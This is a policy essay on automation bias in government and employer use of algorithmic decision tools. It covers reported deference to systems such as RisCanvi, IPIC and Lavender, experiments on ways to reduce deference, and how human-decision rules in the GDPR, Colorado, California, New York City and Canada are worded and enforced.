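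Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend or become violent. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with its result in only 3.2 percent of cases. But staff also answer the questions RisCanvi uses to calculate the result, so their own judgement can shape it. For example, a psychologist who thinks a prisoner is dangerous may answer a question about his attitudes differently, and then have no reason to override the score.

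In Britain, the Home Office uses a tool called IPIC to recommend which immigration cases officials should pursue. Privacy International, a campaign group, obtained documents in 2024 showing that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one. Writing the explanation may take only a minute or two, but an official with a long list of cases has a reason to avoid it. The requirement also gives managers written reasons to criticise when an official rejects a recommendation, but none when an official accepts one.

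This screen is almost the reverse of Virginia's worksheet, which let judges ignore a recommendation without explanation. Kentucky is in between, because judges had to give a reason but could do so in two words on the phone. Comparing override rates across these offices would be very misleading without accounting for these rules.

### Testimony about targets in Gaza

The most serious allegations of deference concern the Israeli army. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war in Gaza.

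According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the system after checking a sample and finding it right about 90 percent of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. If this is true, the human check could catch only a small part of the system's errors, because a man wrongly marked as a militant would pass it.

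The army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It said the systems are databases and tools that help analysts, and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the conditions in international law and the army's own rules.

These accounts are testimony and can't be tested the way researchers tested bail decisions. The officers' stories support each other, and people who admit to taking part in something shameful have little obvious reason to invent it. But six people's accounts can't show how the whole army worked, and nobody outside it has records of how long officers spent on each name or how often they refused. The army's reply cites a rule requiring independent examination, but that doesn't show whether officers followed it, which is the main question.

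### What an override rate can prove

A low override rate may only mean that officials agree with the system, but an extremely low one is suspicious. Two experienced clerks who separately assess the same job-seekers will disagree about some borderline cases. If they would normally disagree about one person in ten, it is very unlikely that each would independently match a computer in more than 99 cases out of 100. An agency could cheaply measure how often clerks disagree by having two of them assess the same sample without seeing the computer's result.

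A low override rate can also prove that mistakes are getting through, if the system's error rate is known. Suppose an audit finds that 10 percent of a system's recommendations are wrong, and officials override 0.58 percent of all recommendations. Even if every override corrected a mistake, officials let through wrong recommendations in 9.42 percent of cases. That alone doesn't prove automation bias, and people may disagree about what counts as a mistake in something like the Polish profiles.

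A high override rate does not prove that judges decide independently, as Kentucky's bail law showed. In Utah, judges rejected most of the system's recommendations to release people, but nearly three in ten of those they did release on its advice would probably have had to post bail without that advice.

Field studies probably find more resistance than the European records for several reasons. Most of them concern judges, who are used to making up their own minds and are hard to punish for a single decision. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal court found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations to release as much as 66 percent of the time. A Polish clerk, by contrast, had a supervisor nearby. The ICE officers also had superiors, and they are the clearest sign in the American evidence that resistance weakens when the agency itself wants the recommended result.

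Judges may also have more to lose by relying on a bad score. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) links their use of scores to concerns about legitimacy, because a score that misrepresents a defendant can damage the authority of the judge who uses it. A clerk who confirms a profile is much less visible, and few people would blame her personally for the result.

The American recommendations were often designed to change what judges did, so they conflicted with existing habits. Staff have much less to object to when a system reproduces their office's usual decisions.

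Records can also miss disagreement that occurs before the official decision. Pretrial officers carry out risk assessments before a judge sees the case, and Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, found that personal, professional and organisational pressures lead these officers to override the recommendations. A judge who then accepts the officer's version appears in the court's records as having agreed with the recommendation. Similarly, Catalan prison staff could influence RisCanvi's result through their answers, and the override rate would not show it.

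Researchers can run a trial only where an agency agrees to one, and an agency that lets outsiders withhold the computer's recommendations at random is probably more open to staff disagreement than most. Dane County's justice council, for example, chose to test its tool before relying on it. A trial would be most useful in offices where staff never seem to disagree with the computer, but those offices may be the least likely to allow one.

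## Tests of ways to reduce deference

Rules that require human oversight assume that an agency can get its staff to defer less, for instance by warning them about errors or making them decide before they see the advice. Researchers have tested several such measures, usually reporting how often people accept wrong advice. This figure can mislead by itself, because a measure that made people reject all advice would reduce it to zero. An agency also needs to know how often its staff would reject correct advice.

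### Deciding first and other prompts to think

An official who sees the system's answer first may never form her own. A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person reason. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" among the early examples.

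Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways to reduce deference to AI advice. They showed 199 people online pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI made suggestions, but picked the wrong ingredient to remove in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw each suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after giving their own answer, which they could then change, after waiting 30 seconds, or after clicking a button.

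Participants who faced a delay or an extra step followed 48 percent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 64 percent for those who saw suggestions immediately. The table shows how often each group picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Delay or extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals with a wrong suggestion | 49% | 8% | 27% |

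The forcing functions undid a little under half of the damage from wrong suggestions, but overall accuracy hardly changed, so participants must have done worse when the suggestion was right. Judging from the averages, their accuracy on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 percent. That estimate is rough, and the fall could be due to chance, but it suggests that the forcing functions reduced justified reliance as well as automation bias.

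Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three forcing functions, but in an office they would take very different amounts of time. For the official with 40 files a day, a 30-second wait on each would add up to 20 minutes. Deciding before she saw the AI's advice could take her 45 minutes per file if she did it properly, so she would finish only nine files a day and lose most of the time the system was meant to save. A quick guess would save that time, but she might not think the case through.

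Deciding first can also make people harder to correct. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. That protects a psychologist who is right from bad advice, but one who is wrong may dismiss advice that would have helped. Answering first does not guarantee independence either. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiments answered before they saw the advice, and may still have deferred to it in almost half of the cases where they disagreed.

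Later results are mixed. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, showed people only part of the explanation for a suggestion. In one study, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. The partial explanations reduced reliance on incorrect suggestions. But *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, cites evidence that forcing functions can make automation bias worse. An agency can't assume that a prompt that worked on pictures of meals will work on its own files.

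### When rejecting more advice stops paying

Suppose an official decides yes-or-no claims. Without a prompt, she accepts 95 percent of the system's right recommendations and 80 percent of its wrong ones. A prompt to think first halves her acceptance of wrong recommendations to 40 percent, but it also makes her doubt some good advice, so she now accepts only 85 percent of the right ones. The number of correct decisions in 1,000 files depends on how often the system is wrong:

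| System's error rate | Correct without the prompt | Correct with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 875 | 825 |
| 20% | 800 | 800 |
| 30% | 725 | 775 |

The prompt stops paying when the system's error rate falls below 20 percent. In general:

break-even error rate = L / (L + G)

Here G is the fall in the share of wrong advice she accepts (0.40) and L is the fall in the share of right advice she accepts (0.10). In the meal experiment, the prompts raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by about five when it was right, so the break-even error rate was roughly a fifth. The simulated AI was wrong a quarter of the time, close to that rate, so the prompts made little difference overall.

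The more accurate the AI system, the harder it is for a prompt that reduces deference to improve decisions overall. If the system is wrong in 5 percent of files, a prompt that cuts officials' acceptance of wrong advice from 80 to 40 percent helps overall only if it lowers their acceptance of right advice by less than about two percentage points. A prompt that helps today could start doing harm after the vendor improves the model.

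This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but an agency might consider refusing an eligible person four times as bad as paying an ineligible one. If it showed the prompt only when the system recommended refusing a claim, each wrongful refusal prevented would count four times as much as each wrongful payment caused. The break-even error rate would then drop from 20 percent to about 6 percent.

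There may also be aims other than accuracy. With a system that is wrong 10 percent of the time, the prompt would lower the official's agreement rate from 93.5 to 80.5 percent. An inspector might welcome this as a sign of independence, although 50 more people in every 1,000 would get the wrong decision. Someone who believes that people should govern people could accept the extra errors, but should know how many to expect.

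### Explanations and the form of the advice

Explanations are supposed to let people spot an AI's bad reasoning. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2020) tested them on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test. About 100 online workers took part in each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or sentences that supported the recommendation.

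The conditions favoured careful work. Participants learned after every review whether they had been right, and they could earn an extra bonus only by beating the AI's accuracy of 84 percent. On beer reviews, people working alone got 82 percent right, and seeing the AI's recommendation and confidence score raised this to 89 percent. When an explanation was added, accuracy was 88 percent, which was not a significant change. The results were similar in the other two tasks. Explanations written by a person rather than software didn't significantly improve decisions about reviews either.

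The flat average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations therefore seem to have increased both justified reliance and automation bias. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5 percent when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes were obvious.

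Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people arguments for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they were no more accurate overall. Officials who doubt a recommendation may likewise still fail to find the right answer.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A welfare system could link the phrase "undeclared income" to the payslip it came from, so that a caseworker could check it in seconds. A paragraph about the claimant's general risk would take longer to read without giving the caseworker anything to check. Fluent text may even do harm. *Who Does What?* cites research by Steyvers and colleagues in which explanations led people to overestimate the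 accuracy of a language model's answers.

Another approach is for the AI to flag information about a case without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, participants kept their original, unbiased decisions.

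This is encouraging because it worked for professionals as well as members of the public. But if flags left decisions unchanged, even a good system that used them might have little influence. Flags seem most suitable where people already decide well alone and the main danger is that a system will make their decisions worse.

### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to give, and the EU's AI Act relies on something similar when it requires overseers to be able to remain aware of automation bias. In her report to NASA, Skitka describes a second flight-simulator experiment that tested what people need to be told. Of its 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. As in the first experiment, the aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to announce six events.

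The researchers told one group of students that they could check the aid's instructions and a second group that they had to. They taught a third group about the two kinds of error people make with automated aids and how to avoid them, and also told it to check. The first group followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, the second 3.31 and the third 2.59. Only the third group did significantly better than the first. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction, but this made no difference.

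Telling students to check the aid therefore worked less well than explaining what goes wrong. Even the students with the fullest training followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions, though they had been trained only minutes earlier and could see the correct information on the same screen. None of the measures reduced the number of events students missed when the aid gave no prompt. This may be because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has nothing to check when no instruction appears. Similar training might help a caseworker question a refusal but not notice a forged document in a file that the software passed.

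The training probably did little to discourage students from following good instructions in this task, because the gauges were always right and checking them would have confirmed that an instruction was good. Real files are less clear, and a nervous official could reject sound advice because of an odd but irrelevant detail.

Adding a second person didn't help either. But the pairs in this experiment watched the same screen, and the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to work through, so the result may not apply to the AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match. If two people each accepted 64 percent of wrong matches independently, both would accept only 41 percent. The benefit would be smaller if both people found the same wrong matches convincing.

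Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested a warning on a task closer to office work. Ninety-three people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two management jobs. The dashboard overrated two applicants for each job and underrated one, for instance because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could discover these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

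Warning participants that similar systems make errors led them to open more detailed pages about applicants' qualifications and personality. In the first task, they opened an average of 15.2, compared with 8.3 for participants who got only basic instructions. The warned group did not choose significantly better applicants. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five best candidates in both tasks, while the other group picked 4.10 in the first and 4.46 in the second. The warned group rated their own decisions more highly.

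Kupfer and colleagues recommend such warnings to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. Their results support the claim that warnings increase checking, but not that they improve decisions. The groups had only about 30 people each and the unwarned participants already did well, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. People who opened more pages tended to choose better applicants, but they may have been more careful to begin with. For now, it would be unwise to treat more checking as proof that oversight works, particularly if staff also become more confident.

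Medical training to prevent thinking errors has had mixed results, although it concerns clinicians' own reasoning and not AI advice. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had learned about common thinking errors made fewer mistakes on written cases in one randomised trial. In another study, training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

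### Answering for the decision

People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. Kupfer and colleagues report that in a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, participants whom the researchers made responsible for their overall performance checked the automated aid more and made significantly better decisions. The improvement suggests that they did not reject much good advice along with the bad.

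Some support comes from a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but that this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable. The result is tentative because there were so few students in each condition.

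Professionals responded less. *Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported that airline-style demands for accountability had no significant effect on the performance of trained pilots in a simulator. A later analysis did find a difference among pilots who already felt accountable. Perhaps that feeling matters more than an instruction, but pilots who have it may differ in other ways too. Professionals may also feel responsible from the start, which would leave less for an experimenter to add.

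Kupfer and colleagues told a third group of participants, much as a data protection officer might, that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons. These participants felt more responsible, scoring 3.50 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for people given basic instructions. But they did not check significantly more or choose better applicants, and the notice did not measurably reduce automation bias or justified reliance.

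Accountability can even increase deference, depending on who is judging. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla point out in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who must answer to someone else may choose what they expect that person to prefer, even if it is a worse decision. The elected judges who followed more detention recommendations just before a vote may have done this. An official whose manager trusts the system will find it safest to agree with it. To encourage independent judgement, the agency would have to hold her responsible for wrongly approving the system's advice as strictly as for wrongly overriding it.

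### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

The British immigration tool IPIC required officials to explain a rejected recommendation but not an accepted one. Requiring reasons for both would correct this, because agreeing would no longer save work. It could also reduce automation bias, because an official who has to write why a refusal is correct may notice that the file doesn't support it. It should discourage justified reliance less than a rule that encourages overrides, because it doesn't favour either accepting or rejecting the recommendation.

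The best evidence for the first half of this argument is an experiment on a different kind of work, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). In it, 2,784 people checked whether an AI had correctly copied figures from companies' greenhouse gas reports, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as wrong. Requiring some of them to correct every figure they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong ones. The extra work of disagreeing therefore increased automation bias, as one would expect from IPIC's design.

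Making officials do extra work when they agree with the AI would not necessarily reduce deference. Kupfer and colleagues' experiment on selecting applicants provides some evidence that it wouldn't. Students who expected questions about their reasons would have had to explain every choice, whether or not it matched the dashboard, yet they did not check significantly more than the others. However, they never had to write anything while deciding, and requiring reasons on the form might have a stronger effect than asking questions afterwards.

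Written reasons also take time away from checking. If the official with 40 files spent three minutes explaining each decision, that would take two of her seven hours, leaving time to check six files properly instead of nine. She could save time by copying the system's own explanation or asking a chatbot for one, but then the reasons would prove little. An agency might do better to let officials disagree with a single click and ask for reasons only on a random sample of all decisions.

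The choice of reviewer also seems to matter. *Bias in the Loop* measured some participants' attitudes to AI one week before its experiment, and those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. An agency could assign sceptics to review its system. But the researchers did not make anyone sceptical, so the result does not show that teaching staff to distrust AI would work equally well.

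### Lighter caseloads

Giving the official more time removes one reason for deferring, that she can't read everything. If her caseload fell from 40 files to 20 and she still checked nine, the system would settle 55 percent of her files instead of 78 percent. Checking all 40 properly would take 30 hours a day, so the agency would need more than four officials in place of one, and the system would then save very little labour.

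Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments suggest that more time reduces automation bias, since people without time pressure were about three times as likely to reject a wrong answer and find the right one. But a puzzle contains everything needed to solve it. An official who spends an extra half-hour rereading the same information the system used may only have more chances to reject good advice. The time is more useful if she spends it calling an employer or getting a missing document.

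Staff also need to know which decisions to check. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) held four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists reviewed an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the system's known weaknesses. The workshops did not measure whether this focus made participants less deferential, but they suggest that an agency could get more from an extra hour of review if it told staff which kinds of files the system handles badly.

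### From short tasks to months of work

None of these experiments followed serving officials over months. The evidence on forcing functions, explanations and the effort of making corrections comes mainly from online tasks, which lasted about 15 minutes in the studies by Buçinca and Bansal and their colleagues. The work on training and accountability relies heavily on students, apart from the pilots, who flew a simulator. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT tested training on serving judges in their own courts, but it included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether they became better at rejecting such advice.

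The length of a test matters because people get used to interruptions. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among doctors, who stop responding to warnings they see too often. An online participant sits through a 30-second delay a dozen times, while an official who handles 40 files a day would do so about 8,800 times in a working year of 220 days. She might think about the claimant during the first few delays but answer email during most of the others.

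## How human-decision rules have been enforced so far

Several governments already have rules for automated decisions whose application depends on how much the machine contributes or how little the person does. A ban on AI holding executive power would need a similar test, so the enforcement record of these rules is probably the best available evidence of how a ban would fare. That record is short, and much of it concerns private employers.

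### One benefits officer under different wordings

Suppose a benefits officer receives 1,000 recommendations a year and follows 970 of them. Some of the rules below would not apply to her. California's covers only businesses, for instance, and Colorado's covers a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency. But treating each rule as if it governed her office makes the wordings easier to compare.

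Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions "based solely" on automated processing. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a recommendation can itself be the decision if the officer draws strongly on it, but her 97 percent agreement rate doesn't settle whether she does. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations, 900 to pay and 100 to refuse. If all 30 of her departures are to pay people the system would have refused, she follows 70 of the 100 recommendations to refuse, well short of the "almost all cases" in SCHUFA. If all 30 are to refuse people it would have paid, she follows all 100. Her agreement rate is the same, but the case for treating a recommendation to refuse as a decision is much stronger in the second example.

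The United Kingdom kept the word "solely" and defined it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which says a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". As a legal standard, meaningful human involvement requires that a person has the power, competence, information and time to reach a different decision, and uses them. The Act gives little detail, though it allows a minister to specify cases that do or don't qualify. It also loosened the old restriction, so an organisation may now let a machine make most such decisions if it informs the people affected and lets them contest the result and get a human to intervene.

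California's 2025 privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rule would not cover an officer who did all this, even if she agreed with the system every time.

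The White House's Office of Management and Budget set a different test for US federal agencies in its 2025 memorandum M-25-21. An AI use is "high-impact", and needs extra safeguards, when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people. The word "a" allows for more than one principal basis, so the AI use could still be high-impact if the officer gave a claimant's payslips as much weight as the recommendation.

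The EU's AI Act classifies a system by risk before any official has used it. The Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use, but Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider might claim this exemption for software that only sorts incoming documents. It can't claim it for a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating things like their finances or behaviour. A system that recommends whether to pay a particular claimant almost certainly does profile people. How often officers follow its recommendations doesn't affect the classification, which depends on what the provider designed the system to do.

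Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019, has the widest wording. It covers technology that either assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, so it would cover the officer's system however often she followed its recommendations.

The table adds Colorado's two laws and compares two versions of the officer, both with an agreement rate of 97 percent. In one, she studies every file. In the other, she opens only the 50 files that look odd to her, changes the result in 30 of them and signs everything else unread.

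| Wording | She studies every file | She reads only 50 | Further fact needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Based solely" (GDPR after SCHUFA) | Perhaps covered | Probably covered | How often she follows recommendations to refuse |
| "No meaningful human involvement" (UK) | Not covered | Covered for unread files | Her time, information and competence |
| "Substantially replace" (California) | Not covered | Covered for unread files | Whether she analysed other information |
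| "A principal basis" (US memorandum) | Arguable | Covered | How much weight she gave the recommendation |
| "Substantial factor" (Colorado, repealed) | Covered | Covered | Whether the output could have altered the result |
| "Materially influence" (Colorado, from 2027) | Depends on the final rules | Covered for most files | Evidence of independent judgement |
| "Not materially influencing" (AI Act exemption) | Covered | Covered | What the provider designed the system to do |
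| "Assists or replaces" (Canada) | Covered | Covered | None |

The wordings have largely the same effect for an officer who leaves files unread, and differ most for one who studies them. An officer who studies the files but follows the system whenever she disagrees with it would probably still fall outside California's rule, even though the system has effective authority in those cases. A legislature that wants people to keep that authority would need wording closer to Colorado's or Canada's. A legislature concerned only about unread files could copy California's.

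The officer and her employer also hold most of the facts in the last column, and this matters more for enforcement than the choice of words.

### Colorado's two laws

In 2024 Colorado passed a broad AI law covering any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person. To meet this test, a system only had to assist with the decision and be capable of altering it, according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*. Businesses objected to the law's extensive duties to assess and manage risk, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The legislature thus repealed the "substantial factor" test before it took effect. Connecticut has since revived the phrase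 in a law on employment decisions that takes effect in October 2027, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions on public benefits, jobs, housing, credit and several other areas. It applies when an AI output "materially influences" such a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The privacy law blog Byte Back (2026) points out that this definition doesn't address the human's role at all. California's rules take effect on the same day, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the two states' thresholds as "vastly different".

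The agreement rate can't show whether an output affected the outcome. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed to deal with this through a presumption. Under its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an output would be presumed to have influenced a decision if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker reviewed it before or while deciding, and the decision matched it. The organisation could then try to prove otherwise. The rule would initially presume influence in up to 970 of the benefits officer's decisions.

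The Department offered two versions of the rule, which differ in how an organisation can rebut the presumption. Under the first, it could show that the officer had recorded her own judgement before she saw the output, or produce other persuasive evidence that her judgement was independent. Under the second, it would only have to show that she had analysed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and that she had the authority and knowledge to decide. The second version is much easier to satisfy after the event, because an officer who followed the system could usually find something in the file to support the result, as the sentencing judge could in *Loomis*.

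Business groups objected to the presumption itself. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Colorado ADMT* argued that a person may reach the same conclusion as the system on separate evidence, so a match doesn't prove that the output caused the decision. That is logically right, but the organisation can rebut a presumption, and it is far better placed than a rejected claimant to prove what its staff did. The Amsterdam court similarly put the burden on Uber. The draft of 6 October evidently still contained the presumption, since Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, again asked for a narrower one on the Chamber's behalf. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), called for stronger rules.

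The law has a gap for chatbots whatever the final rules contain, because it excludes tools that people use "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. A language model that leaves a doctor's letter out of its summary of a claimant's file may well change the decision without recommending anything, and an agency could argue that the law doesn't apply because the model only summarised.

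A person who loses out can ask for meaningful human review by somebody who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The organisation has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Because this review happens only on request and after the first decision, the first officer could approve every refusal without reading it, as long as a colleague properly reviewed the few that claimants challenged.

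Enforcement will probably start slowly. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, and must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation first. Crenshaw quotes the Attorney General's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", which would not easily cover an office whose staff had gradually stopped reading files. In April 2026 the US District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) also suspended enforcement until it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the suspension applies to the replacement law too and covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the ruling. The duties could therefore begin in January before anyone can enforce them.

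### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had a similar rule in force since July 2023, and outsiders have examined the results. Local Law 144 covers software that private employers and city agencies use to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement in hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must test the software every year for racial and gender bias. The employer or agency must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

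The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the phrase "substantially assist or replace" when it wrote the detailed rules. Software now counts only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

- relies on it alone
- gives it more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

An employer can avoid all three without changing its software. If it gives an applicant's score 40 percent of the weight and the CV and interview 30 percent each, the law applies. If it changes the weights to 33 percent for the score, 33 for the CV and 34 for the interview, the law no longer applies, even though the score still settles many close cases. Few recruiters write down such weights. If a recruiter says she reads the score but cares more about the interview, she has described a process the law doesn't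 cover, and a rejected applicant has no way to contradict her.

*Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers used this freedom. In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, as a diligent job-seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Even among the 267 employers with openings in New York City at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

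Nobody knows how many of the employers had to comply, so the 5 percent figure can't be read as a compliance rate. Some may not have used such software, and others may have emailed their notices to applicants. The sample also leaned towards firms that hire Cornell graduates. The phrase "null compliance" in the paper's title means that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was never subject to it.

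Many of the employers seem to have decided that the law didn't cover them. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply. Some told applicants on their websites that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, but that doesn't exempt an employer that gives the tool more weight than anything else. One published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its software. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said an employer can "sort of unilaterally opt out" by deciding that the law doesn't apply.

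Employers also had a reason to choose that answer. An employer that admits the law applies may have to publish an audit that reveals a racial disparity, which could help somebody sue it under federal discrimination law. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A government office would face a similar choice under a ban on AI decision-making, since admitting that officials follow the software could expose thousands of its past decisions to challenge.

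The city did little to check what employers told it. The New York State Comptroller audited the Department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Department had reviewed 32 companies' published material and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The Department had not used its own enforcement workbook in these reviews or asked the city's technology office for help.

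The Department otherwise relied on complaints and received very few. When the auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring software, 75 percent of their test calls never reached the Department. Better routing would only partly help, because an applicant who receives an ordinary rejection doesn't know that a score was involved, and neither does a benefit claimant whose refusal is signed by an official.

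The Department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including one to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their software. That could improve enforcement considerably. But the three-part test comes from the Department's own rules. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which runs to June 2027, lists no plan to change the test, so inspectors will still have to show how much weight a recruiter gave to a score.

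### European decisions on token review

European data protection authorities have had stronger powers for longer. In their joint guidelines, on which the Amsterdam court based its standard in the Uber case, they also warn organisations not to fabricate human involvement. A decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result.

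Portugal's authority considered this problem in 2021, when a university planned to use software to monitor students during online exams. The software rated how suspicious each student's behaviour was, and teachers decided how to respond. The authority did not accept the teachers' final say as a sufficient safeguard. The university had given them no clear criteria for interpreting the ratings, so they might routinely confirm the software's results.

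The Portuguese authority, like the Austrian one in the employment service case, was predicting how people would behave. Acting early can prevent harm, but the authority has no record of actual decisions to cite, and an organisation can answer with a manual and a training course. If the authority waits for a record, it has to establish what reviewers did with each case.

Violations are clearest when there is no human reviewer. Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly because couriers had no proper way to get a human to intervene in decisions by the system that scored them and allocated their work. An investigator can establish the lack of a reviewer from the company's procedures. It takes much more work to show that a reviewer with the power to change the result never really uses it.

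Fines may also be unavailable when the offender is a government. The GDPR lets each member state decide whether, and how far, its data protection authorities can fine public bodies. Even where they can, a fine is a weak deterrent because a ministry pays it to another part of the same state. An authority can still order a public office to stop using a system, as Austria's did, and such an order may be more useful than a fine for enforcing a ban on AI decision-making.

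### Governments that supervise themselves

Canada's directive avoids New York's main problem by covering systems that assist officials, so a department can't escape it by saying that a person makes the decision. The department has to complete a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The questionnaire places the system on one of four levels according to its likely effects, and at the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

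An official can meet that last requirement by signing every recommendation unread, and the published assessment describes how the department intends to use the system, not how often officials depart from its recommendations. The directive does ensure that the system is covered, which Local Law 144 did not. It also requires testing, notice to the people affected and explanations of decisions. But departments answer the questionnaire themselves, and the Treasury Board, which is responsible for making them comply with the directive, is also part of the government.

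The American memorandum M-25-21 gives agencies even more room than employers had in New York, where an inspector could come from outside the company. The memorandum presumes that some uses, including decisions on federal benefits, are high-impact, but an agency can conclude that a system isn't high-impact because it isn't a principal basis for the agency's decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the required safeguards in some circumstances.

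### Duties that have not started

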